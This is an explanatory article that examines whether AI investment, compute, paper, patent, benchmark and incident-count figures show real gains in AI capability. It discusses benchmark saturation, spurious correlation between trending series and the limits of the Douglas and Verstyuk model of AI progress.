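# Do AI growth and activity metrics show real progress in capability?

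## What AI progress measures count

Measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are figures that researchers, companies and governments use to track how the field is changing. Some, called activity metrics, count things such as investment, papers, patents, users and lines of code. Others measure how well AI systems do at set tasks, such as answering exam questions or operating a computer. Most figures of both kinds have risen steeply over the past decade. The number of papers would rise with the number of researchers even if the systems they study did not improve, yet people often cite both kinds of figures together as proof that AI systems are becoming more able. Capability is what an AI system can do, and field growth is the rise in the people, money and computing that go into AI.

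The AI Index, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), separated activity from technical performance in its first edition. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived the project because people discussing AI were "flying blind", as he told Stanford News (*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*). *The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2017) put conference attendance and venture capital for AI start-ups under "Volume of Activity", the "how much" of the field. It put measures such as how well computers understand images and prove mathematical theorems under "Technical Performance", the "how good". The report also introduced an AI Vibrancy Index, which combined trends from academia and industry to quantify how lively the field was. Liveliness is a fair term, because high conference attendance shows that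 many people are interested in AI but does not show what the systems can do.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, still gives inputs and performance separate chapters, but its summary separates them less clearly. The first takeaway is headed with the claim that AI capability is accelerating and reaching more people than ever. The text below it gives industry's share of notable models (over 90%), some test results, the share of organisations that have adopted AI (88%) and the share of university students who use it (four in five). The adoption figures support the claim about reach. Only the test results bear on whether capability is accelerating, and industry's share of models is relevant to neither claim.

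### From resources to results

AI progress measures cover a series of linked stages. Resources support activity, some of that activity produces AI systems, their test scores are evidence of capability, and capability may change results in real work. A measure of one stage can rise without a rise in the next.

Some measures count resources, meaning money, people and computing power. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, but the additional graduates went into academia, while industry produced nearly all the notable models. For computing power, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives a world total of about 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The total has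 grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

That figure describes existing chips. Training compute is narrower: it is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to fit a body of data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

Both compute figures are largely estimates, and their sources overlap with those of other measures. Analysts infer the chip total from companies' revenue, financial disclosures and market reports, so it partly depends on the same accounts as the financial figures. Several leading developers no longer disclose how they trained their models. Stanford HAI explains that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates training compute for these models from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and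 the amount of data. Where neither method is feasible, benchmark performance can serve as a proxy, on the assumption that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute. Comparing scores with compute is then partly circular for any model estimated that way, because its compute figure was itself derived from scores.

Some measures count activity, such as papers, patents and software projects. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, and patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents. Stanford HAI found about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Most were personal or experimental. Only 206,880 of them, under 4%, had ten or more stars, which users give to projects that interest them. The two counts have grown along similar paths, so the ten-star minimum changes the apparent size of the activity far more than its trend.

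The number of models on Epoch AI's list of notable models fell from 98 for 2024 to 95 for 2025, even though computing capacity and test scores both rose in 2025. The compilers select models by hand and keep adding older ones, so this small drop may disappear. Even so, the number of notable models did not grow with computing capacity that year, and the lower count did not mean that the models were weaker.

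Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One current benchmark, OSWorld, tests AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on ordinary computer tasks across several operating systems. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance.

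A benchmark stops being informative when it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A gap between 98% and 99% may come from a few badly worded questions, which is a much less plausible explanation for a gap between 12% and 66%. Saturation can happen quickly. The leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. A saturated test can hide progress because systems can improve without scoring higher, whereas activity metrics such as paper counts can rise even when systems haven't improved.

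A percentage can mislead readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. Stanford HAI describes performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, as rising from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. These are percentages of a human baseline. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from late 2025, solved about 76% and 77% of the problems. Someone who took "nearly 100%" to mean that almost no problems were left unsolved would have missed the roughly one quarter that each of these models failed.

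Inferring capability from scores is harder, because each score measures performance on one test and ability is uneven. A strong result on one task may not predict the result on another. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model reported by Stanford HAI was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans.

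Two measures are meant to capture more than any single test can. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, which allows comparisons over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. The time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

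The latest ECI figure, from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, is 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier values can shift by a few points. The ECI covers only AI models, so these numbers don't support Globaia's claim that AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology.

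The last measure is results in real work. Stanford HAI reports studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects in tasks that require more judgement. The gains are worthwhile but far smaller than the jump on OSWorld, though the two are only loosely comparable. OSWorld measures how often a system finishes a task by itself. The productivity studies measure how much more people get done with the tool, when they also have to write the request, check the answer and fit it into the rest of their work. Adoption is also a weak guide to these results. Although 88% of organisations report using AI, the share deploying AI agents is still in single digits in nearly every business function.

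### Exponential growth, doubling time and log scales

Most AI growth figures describe exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is seven months, a stock of 100 chips grows to 200 after seven months, 400 after fourteen and 1,600 after twenty-eight. If the doubling time is four months, the stock doubles seven times instead of four over the same twenty-eight months and reaches 12,800.

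If a quantity multiplies by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. For world computing capacity, g is 3.3, so the doubling time is 0.58 years, or about seven months.

For several years, METR's time horizon had about the same doubling time as computing capacity. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a report first published in The New York Times, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, and more recently every three to four. The match is only suggestive, because the two series cover different periods and the capacity figure includes chips that serve users as well as those that train models. The faster recent doubling matters more than it may seem to, since the difference in the example above is eightfold after little more than two years.

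Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic (log) scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor: 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which makes it easy to see whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Stanford HAI uses log scales for parameters and training compute for this reason. But differences in size are hard to judge by eye, because a model with ten times the training compute of another appears only one step higher.

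The same models can show exponential progress on one measure and linear progress on another. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. METR's horizon, measured in hours of human work, has grown roughly exponentially. Both trends are valid, so the claim that "AI progress is exponential" is incomplete without a named measure.

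On both measures, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90% in April for the ECI and 40% in October for the time horizon. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but rather poor evidence of how much.

### Whether systems improved, and what improved them

Arguments about these figures often confuse whether AI systems have become more capable with what caused the gain. A sceptic may deny that a new model is more capable because it is "only" the old one with more computing power. An enthusiast may take a rising score as evidence that researchers have found better methods, or that the rise will continue.

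A gain in capability is real even if it came from more compute or data. In an early interview with Stanford HAI, Ray Perrault, one of the AI Index's creators, gave the example of speech recognition, which became much more practical because developers could collect vast numbers of speech samples for systems to learn from. Similarly, if an agent completes two-thirds of the tasks on OSWorld and earlier agents completed about one in eight, then, barring faults in the test, it can do things they could not, even if the whole gain came from spending.

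Perrault also said that performance can be measured by whether a system can do the same job with less data and computing. Jack Clark, another of the index's creators, contrasted a useful system that takes enough energy to boil the ocean with a somewhat useful one that runs on a triple-A battery. A test score alone would rank the first system higher without accounting for the energy each one uses.

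The cause of recent gains matters mainly because it affects whether progress will last. If those gains depended entirely on computing capacity growing 3.3 times a year, five more years at that rate would multiply capacity by about 390, from 17.1 million H100-equivalents to some 6.7 billion. Chips are becoming more efficient, but AI data centres already have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York state, and the expansion would also have to be paid for. Gains from better methods could continue on a fixed budget for as long as researchers kept finding improvements, though how long that would be is uncertain.

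Real models are rarely a clean example of either. Olmo 3.1 Think, an openly released model with 32 billion parameters, is roughly one-ninetieth the size of xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI describes its results as "comparable" to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, including a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, and credits careful selection and cleaning of its training data. "Comparable" is generous, since the accompanying chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. The result is still striking for such a small model, and it suggests that better methods can replace a good deal of size. How much computing they replace is less clear, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters.

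The cause of the 2024 speed-up is also hard to identify. Epoch AI observes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries things and receives a reward for success. These new methods may have contributed, but the world's stock of AI chips was also more than tripling each year at the time, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much of the speed-up came from the methods and how much from greater computing power.

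## Why the measures rise together

Most comparisons between AI measures have the same problem as the 2024 speed-up. Investment, computing capacity, papers and test scores have all risen for years, so almost any two of them will rise together. A third factor may be driving both, each may be driving the other, or the two may be unrelated.

### Shared causes

Computing power has grown partly because companies buy more chips and partly because the chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together, these increased computing power by a factor of about 2.6 a year, doubling it every nine months. Hardware costs rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, so a dollar bought about a third more computing power each year.

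Cheaper computing can raise several measures at once. Researchers can run more experiments and write more papers, developers can train larger models that score higher on benchmarks, and companies can afford to serve more users. The number of papers and the number of users would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Hiring can also raise several measures at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. If a company doubles its staff and then files more patents and releases better models, we can learn little about the models from the patents, because the hiring could account for both.

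A cause that makes several measures rise together can also improve capability. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite an earlier finding that computing power explained 71% of the variation in models' performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Some of that 71% may be due to better methods, since newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute.

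### Feedback between money and results

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which more capable AI brings in money, which buys the computing power and data that make the next models more capable. The strength of the loop depends on how much of a gain each step passes on. For illustration, suppose 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises a company's budget by 1.2%. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, so 1% more compute leads to a 0.6% larger budget for the next round. Growth that depends on this loop alone slows down over time if the product is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1.

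Chip purchases fit this account. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The models' results probably drew in money. But Nvidia's H100 chip led the 2023 surge, and a much better chip adds capacity even if buyers spend no more.

Investment can also rise before results improve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and less on current revenue. If investors pay now because they expect better models next year, the spending comes first even though the expected results prompted it, so timing is a poor guide to cause. Rising investment also does little to confirm rising test scores, because some investors put their money in after seeing the scores.

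AI systems also help researchers build better AI systems, which creates another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop could keep progress accelerating, with no further growth in staff or computing power, if each one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, so it could be far off, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. But if the estimate is about right, AI progress would slow without further growth in staff and computing power.

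### Correlation between growing series

Two measures can also rise together without being connected. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1 (exactly in step). Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary significance test, the odds against getting such a high correlation by chance were many millions to one.

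Yule wrote that a determined enthusiast could attribute both declines to the progress of science. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record. The test fails here because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. The Church's share of marriages in one year was close to its share the year before, so 46 years of data contain far fewer than 46 separate pieces of evidence.

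To show how this happens, Yule took two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But over a short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. The record of modern AI is also short. Deep learning, the technique behind most current systems, began to spread rapidly around 2010, and nearly every measure of the field has risen since.

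Unrelated series can appear related even when neither has a steady trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test should have found a "significant" relationship in about 5% of the pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the test found a significant relationship 96% of the time.

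Collecting more data may not help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that the correlation between some nonstationary series does not seem to settle at a fixed value, even when the series are independent.

A small example shows how much a shared upward trend can hide. Series A and series B both start at 100.

| Year | Growth of A | Level of A | Growth of B | Level of B |
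|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 30% | 130 | 40% | 140 |
| 2 | 50% | 195 | 40% | 196 |
| 3 | 30% | 254 | 20% | 235 |
| 4 | 50% | 380 | 20% | 282 |

The levels have a correlation of about 0.97, and taking logarithms raises it to 0.98, but the growth rates have a correlation of exactly 0. A had its faster growth in years 2 and 4, and B in years 1 and 2, so knowing whether A grew faster in a given year doesn't help predict whether B did.

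One remedy is therefore to compare growth rates, and another is to fit a trend to each series and compare the deviations from it. If we fit a constant growth rate to A and to B, the deviations have a correlation of about −0.2, which, with only five points, is no evidence of a link.

The difference can be just as large in real data. Granger and Newbold cite a study that tried to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962 using the money supply and another category of spending. Its R², the share of the variation that the explanatory series account for, was 0.99 for the levels. For the year-to-year changes it was −0.03. (The figures include an adjustment for the number of explanatory series, which is why one can fall below zero.)

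A low correlation between growth rates does not rule out a real connection. Chips bought this year may not affect test scores until next year or later, in which case a same-year comparison would miss the effect. Granger and Newbold recommended analysing both levels and changes, and warned that no single rule works for every series.

Better evidence comes from an event that directly changes one measure and can affect the other only through the link being tested. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a case from outside AI. When Britain built the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility, nearby scientists gained research equipment that scientists elsewhere did not. Their publication output rose relative to that of other British scientists, which is good evidence that the equipment helped.

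The 2023 surge in AI chips is a less useful shock. The ECI began rising faster in April 2024, about when one might expect the new chips to have an effect, but earlier AI results had helped cause the surge, and reasoning models arrived later in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which AI companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

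### The Douglas and Verstyuk model

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, try to explain five decades of AI output with only two inputs, computing power and researchers:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. A is productivity, and the authors estimate its average level separately for each measure of output. The exponents mean that 1% more computing power raises output by about 0.2%, and 1% more researchers raises it by about 0.8%.

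Douglas and Verstyuk calculate K by dividing American investment in computers by the price of computing power, adding up the results over time and subtracting depreciation. Nearly all the growth in K comes from falling prices. For L, they count people employed in the United States as computer scientists or computer systems analysts.

The exponents come from industry accounts. Standard theory implies that, in a competitive industry, an input's exponent in such a formula equals its share of income. In 2017, pay made up about 80% of value added in the American scientific research and development industry. That gives 0.8 for researchers and leaves 0.2 for computing power.

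In the model, papers and patents grow much more slowly than computing power, as they have in practice. If only computing power, K, increases, it must grow 32-fold for output to double, because 32^0.2 = 2. A 32-fold increase is five doublings, so if computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every ten. That matches the long-run growth of AI papers and patents.

The ten-year figure assumes that the number of researchers stays constant. On a log scale, the growth rate of output is 0.2 times that of computing power plus 0.8 times that of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew 4% a year, output would grow at 0.2 × 0.347 + 0.8 × 0.039, or about 0.10 a year, and double in about seven years.

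Douglas and Verstyuk report an R² of 0.93 for patents and 0.88 for papers, using the measured history of both inputs. The fits are looser for performance, with an R² of 0.79 for the Elo ratings of chess programs (scores based on results against other players), 0.71 for a language benchmark and 0.66 for image recognition. The R² is 0.73 for their own index of benchmark results, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index.

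### What the fits prove

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from industry accounts, so they could not adjust them to make the curve fit, which counts in the model's favour. The results also rule out AI output growing in proportion to computing power, since a prediction that doubled every two years would be far from the actual counts of papers and patents.

They are much weaker evidence that computing power and researchers produced the growth. If the data and the prediction both grow at perfectly steady rates, R² equals 1 − (1 − p/g)², where p is the predicted growth rate and g is the actual one. Even a formula that contained only the date and a growth rate half the actual one would then have an R² of 0.75, higher than the model achieved for the language benchmark, image recognition or the ASOTA index.

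The model's errors also follow a pattern. Papers and patents were mostly above the model's predictions in the earlier decades and below them in the last one, while performance measures, especially chess ratings, showed the opposite pattern. Granger and Newbold argue that when errors are strongly related from one period to the next, the equation has the wrong form, no matter how high its R² is.

The measures grow at different speeds, which is one sign of what may be wrong with the model. Over the whole period, papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while the performance measures doubled every two and a half to three years. Since 2012, patents have grown as fast as the performance measures. The model predicts the same growth for every measure in any given year unless productivity changes, so it cannot explain the gap by itself.

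The "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm for AI fell, might have provided a useful shock for studying why the measures rise together. Douglas and Verstyuk say that the winters of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 do not look like outliers. But their data have only one observation per decade before 2000, so a slump could begin and end between two observations without showing up.

### How much compute AI research uses

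K includes computing power of every kind, and in the model AI research has always used the same fraction of it. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt this assumption themselves. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Nvidia also sells to gamers and to customers abroad, so this is only a rough guide, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with a constant share. More recent figures also suggest that the share has risen. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, far faster than the 1.4 times a year that a two-year doubling implies.

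The count of researchers has the same weakness. Most computer scientists and systems analysts do not work on AI, so L is reliable only if AI researchers have remained a constant share of that group. Rapid hiring at leading AI companies makes this doubtful too.

The model's prediction would be closer to the test scores if AI's share of total computing power had risen. If that share rose sixfold over twelve years while total computing power doubled every two years, AI compute doubled about every 1.4 years. With the number of researchers growing 4% a year, the predicted doubling time for output would then be 5.3 years, still about twice the doubling time observed for the performance measures.

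Douglas and Verstyuk also consider a much faster rate of compute growth, based on research that found the compute used to train notable models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, the model implies that output doubles every two and a half years, even if the number of researchers doesn't grow. This fits the test scores but worsens the fit to papers. The model can match either kind of measure, but only with a different compute series for each, and the theory gives no reason to treat the measures differently.

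The exponent of 0.2 is also uncertain. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest it may be too high, because the 20% of income left after paying workers also covers other inputs, such as energy. But AI research is unusually dependent on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 151 computer vision models and estimated that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. Equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending in that research, depending on the field. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, although that includes the cost of serving users.

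Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two-thirds all counted as computing power, the method that gave an exponent of 0.2 would give about 0.67. The predicted doubling time changes a great deal with these choices:

| Exponent on compute | AI compute doubles every | Growth in researchers | Output doubles every |
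|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 years | none | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 2 years | 4% a year | 7 years |
| 0.2 | 1.4 years | 4% a year | 5.3 years |
| 0.2 | 6 months | none | 2.5 years |
| 0.67 | 2 years | none | 3 years |

This uncertainty also weakens one of Douglas and Verstyuk's main conclusions, that researchers are an underrated source of progress. The model's large weight on researchers is an assumption based on the share of pay in the research industry as a whole, not an estimate from the AI data.

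The equation also assumes that researchers and computing power can partly replace each other, so that more of either always helps. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests how easily one can replace the other in AI research and gets opposite results from two models. In the first, they are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced models, they are hardly substitutes at all. If the second model is right, extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, and an exponent of 0.8 for researchers would be badly misleading.

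Douglas and Verstyuk also cite scaling laws as support. These are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Their exponents are roughly 0.05 to 0.15, which Douglas and Verstyuk consider remarkably close to 0.2. But the difference is large in practice, because doubling output takes 32 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.2 and 1,024 times as much with an exponent of 0.1. Scaling laws also describe one type of model on one task, whereas the economic model covers a whole field in which researchers keep inventing new types of model.

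### The ASOTA index

Douglas and Verstyuk built the ASOTA index to keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate. It draws on 8,858 task-dataset pairs from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. The index can keep rising as researchers add new benchmarks.

The index's daily growth is the product of two numbers. The first is the average improvement over previous records, weighted toward benchmarks with more results. The second is the number of benchmarks that are new or have a new record that day, divided by the number added over the past year. If researchers added 100 benchmarks in the past year and five records improve today by an average of 10%, the index rises by 10% × 5/100, or 0.5%. If ten records improve by the same average, it rises by 1%.

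The extra five records could mean that AI has improved at a wider range of tasks, which would be a real gain in capability. They could also mean that more researchers submitted results, or that one team tested the same model on several similar datasets. New benchmarks add to the day's count and create new records to break, but they also increase the yearly total in the denominator.

The index therefore combines performance with activity. More than a thousand of its benchmarks have at least ten results each, but most have fewer than ten, so a large part of its coverage depends on where researchers chose to publish. When ASOTA and the number of AI papers rise together, it is partly because both count the same research.

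## Papers, patents and incident counts

AI papers and patents grew quickly for a decade, but their growth slowed in 2024. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, but the 2024 total was only 6.3% higher than the year before. AI patent grants rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, and grew 8.2% in the last year. In 2023, papers grew 19.7% and patents 29.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Test scores improved faster as this growth slowed, with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising more quickly from April 2024.

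The slowdown may be partly an artefact of delays. Databases can take until the middle of a year to record all the previous year's papers, and patents granted in 2024 protect inventions from earlier years. Even if the slowdown is real, it is not evidence that AI systems were improving more slowly.

The number of AI projects on GitHub rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, including a 23.7% increase from 2024 to 2025. Interest in them grew much less in 2025, when users gave AI projects 18.2 million new stars, only about 3% more than in 2024.

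### What counts as an AI paper or patent

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers covers English-language papers that OpenAlex, an open database of research, lists under computer science and that a program then classifies as AI. The program searches the title and abstract for about 2,400 AI topics and closely related wording, and discards outliers. These criteria don't test whether a paper contributes anything to AI. The count can include a study that uses a standard neural network to sort X-rays and leave out a better learning method published in a physics journal.

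Many of these papers have not been through peer review. About 62,500 of the 2024 papers, roughly a quarter, were in repositories, where researchers post work before or without formal publication. Journals published about 124,000, or 48%, although the text of Stanford HAI's chapter gives their share as 62.8%.

The 2025 edition of the AI Index was the first to use OpenAlex. The 2024 edition used another source and counted just over 240,000 AI papers for 2022. The growth rate in the 2025 edition implies about 203,000 for the same year. Joining the two series would show almost no growth between 2022 and 2023, while the 2025 edition alone shows growth of nearly 20%.

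Patent counts depend on similar choices. Stanford HAI searches titles and abstracts for AI keywords, adds patents with AI-related classification codes, and keeps only granted patents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics* also combines keywords and codes, but assigns each invention to the year of its first patent application. An invention filed in 2020 and granted in 2024 therefore appears four years earlier in the Observatory's data. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* describes a method designed to let analysts easily add new terms, such as those for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Each addition can raise the count even if no one files another patent.

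*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of this effect by applying four definitions of an AI patent to the same American patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | What it picks out | AI patents found | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 | Growth accelerating |
| WIPO (the UN's patent agency) | AI software and hardware | 159,000 | Growth accelerating |
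| Science | Patents that cite AI research | 178,000 | Slowing |
| USPTO (the American patent office) | AI used within other inventions | 595,000 | Slowing |

The largest of the four counts is eleven times the smallest. Together the methods found 732,000 patents, but only about 10,000 of them, or 1.37%, met all four definitions. That percentage slightly overstates the disagreement, because the keyword method found only 54,000 patents, so at most 7.4% of the total could have met all four. Still, only about a fifth of the keyword patents did.

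The trends matter more here than the totals, because the choice of definition determines whether AI patenting was speeding up or slowing down. If every definition produced the same growth rate, a researcher could use any of them to track progress consistently.

GitHub's definition is broad too. It includes projects with AI labels or keywords and projects that depend on any of several software libraries. One is SciPy, a general library for scientific calculation, so some projects in the total probably have little to do with AI.

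### Shares and denominators

The number of AI papers can rise just because computer science as a whole is growing. Measuring AI's share of all computer science papers removes that effect. This share rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, so AI grew much faster than the rest of the field. The number of AI papers rose by a factor of 2.4, while the shares imply that the total number of computer science papers grew by a factor of only about 1.2.

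By the same figures, the number of computer science papers outside AI fell from about 370,000 to 339,000. Some researchers probably moved into AI. Others may have done much the same work as before but started using AI methods or mentioning AI in their abstracts, which would be enough for the classifier to count their papers as AI. In 2024, AI's share fell to 40.9% even though the number of AI papers rose, because the total grew faster.

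Shares can also mislead when the denominator changes. Machine learning's reported share of AI papers fell from 75.7% in the 2025 edition to 37% in the 2026 edition, even though the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. The 37% matches machine learning's share of all the topic labels in the chart, and a paper can have several labels. Machine learning's share of papers was still about 76%.

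Missing data can have the same effect. China's share of AI papers appears to have dropped from 23.2% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2024, but the share of papers with no known country nearly doubled, from 20.7% to 39.3%. Among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2% in both years. Its share of all papers would have fallen only if Chinese papers had become less likely than others to lack a known country.

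An alternative to counting patents is to count citations from later patents, on the theory that influential inventions are cited more. China received 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12.1%. But American patents received 51.9% of the citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8%. Only 19% of American patents had no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Similarly, *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) finds signs that Europe's small share of AI patents is of relatively high quality.

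The contrast between China and the United States is partly due to timing. The citation figures cover fifteen years, and the American share of grants peaked at 42.8% in 2015, so American patents have had longer to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. Citations are still a good reason not to treat every patent as equal, but they are a rough measure of patent quality and an even rougher measure of what AI systems can do.

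### Reported AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, the most in any year and 55% more than the 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022.

The number of reported AI incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often use leads to an incident and how often incidents are reported. The count can therefore rise without AI becoming more dangerous per use. For example, if use grew by 40% in a year and the share of incidents reported grew by 11%, the count would rise by about 55% even if the risk per use stayed the same.

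Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Incidents have roughly quadrupled since 2022, which may well be slower than the growth in use. But the adoption figure covers only generative AI, while the database also includes incidents with older kinds of system. Nobody has a count of how often people use all the systems the database covers, so we cannot calculate a reliable rate of incidents per use.

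Incident counts also depend heavily on reporting methods. Human editors review each case in the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but favours prominent cases and English-language media. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories in many languages. It recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in a year. Both series have risen sharply, so the increase isn't due only to one database's methods. However, both rely on media coverage, and journalists now write far more about AI.

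A survey gives a better measure of how common incidents are, because it also includes organisations that had none. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents therefore seem to have become more frequent at affected organisations, while the share of organisations affected stayed the same. The survey excludes China and relies on organisations to notice and admit their own incidents. It would also miss many harms to the public, such as when fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans to send them money.

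That fraud also shows why incident counts are a poor measure of capability. More realistic video makes such fraud easier, so better AI can cause more incidents. It can also cause fewer by making fewer mistakes, and the total combines both effects.

### More papers without more knowledge

The simplest reason for more papers is more authors. Stanford HAI also counts a paper with authors from three countries once for each country, so more international collaboration would raise the national totals even if the number of papers stayed the same.

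Incentives also affect these counts. Universities often hire and promote researchers partly for their publications, which rewards splitting one result into several papers. Governments have sometimes paid for patents directly. In 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications that year and to end subsidies for granted patents by 2025, because the payments encouraged applications with little inventive value. China accounts for about three-quarters of AI patents, so its subsidy policy considerably affects the world total.

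Language models have made papers quicker to write. *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. It estimated the share of model-written text from changes in word frequencies, because language models overuse certain words. The share was highest in computer science, at up to 22%. The method works on large collections of papers, but it cannot distinguish an author who used a model to correct grammar from one who used it to write the argument.

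In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints from three repositories. They identified when each author's abstracts first showed signs of a language model, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main repository for AI research, and over 50% more on the other two, which cover biology and social science. Some may have adopted the tools because they already had more papers to write, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase.

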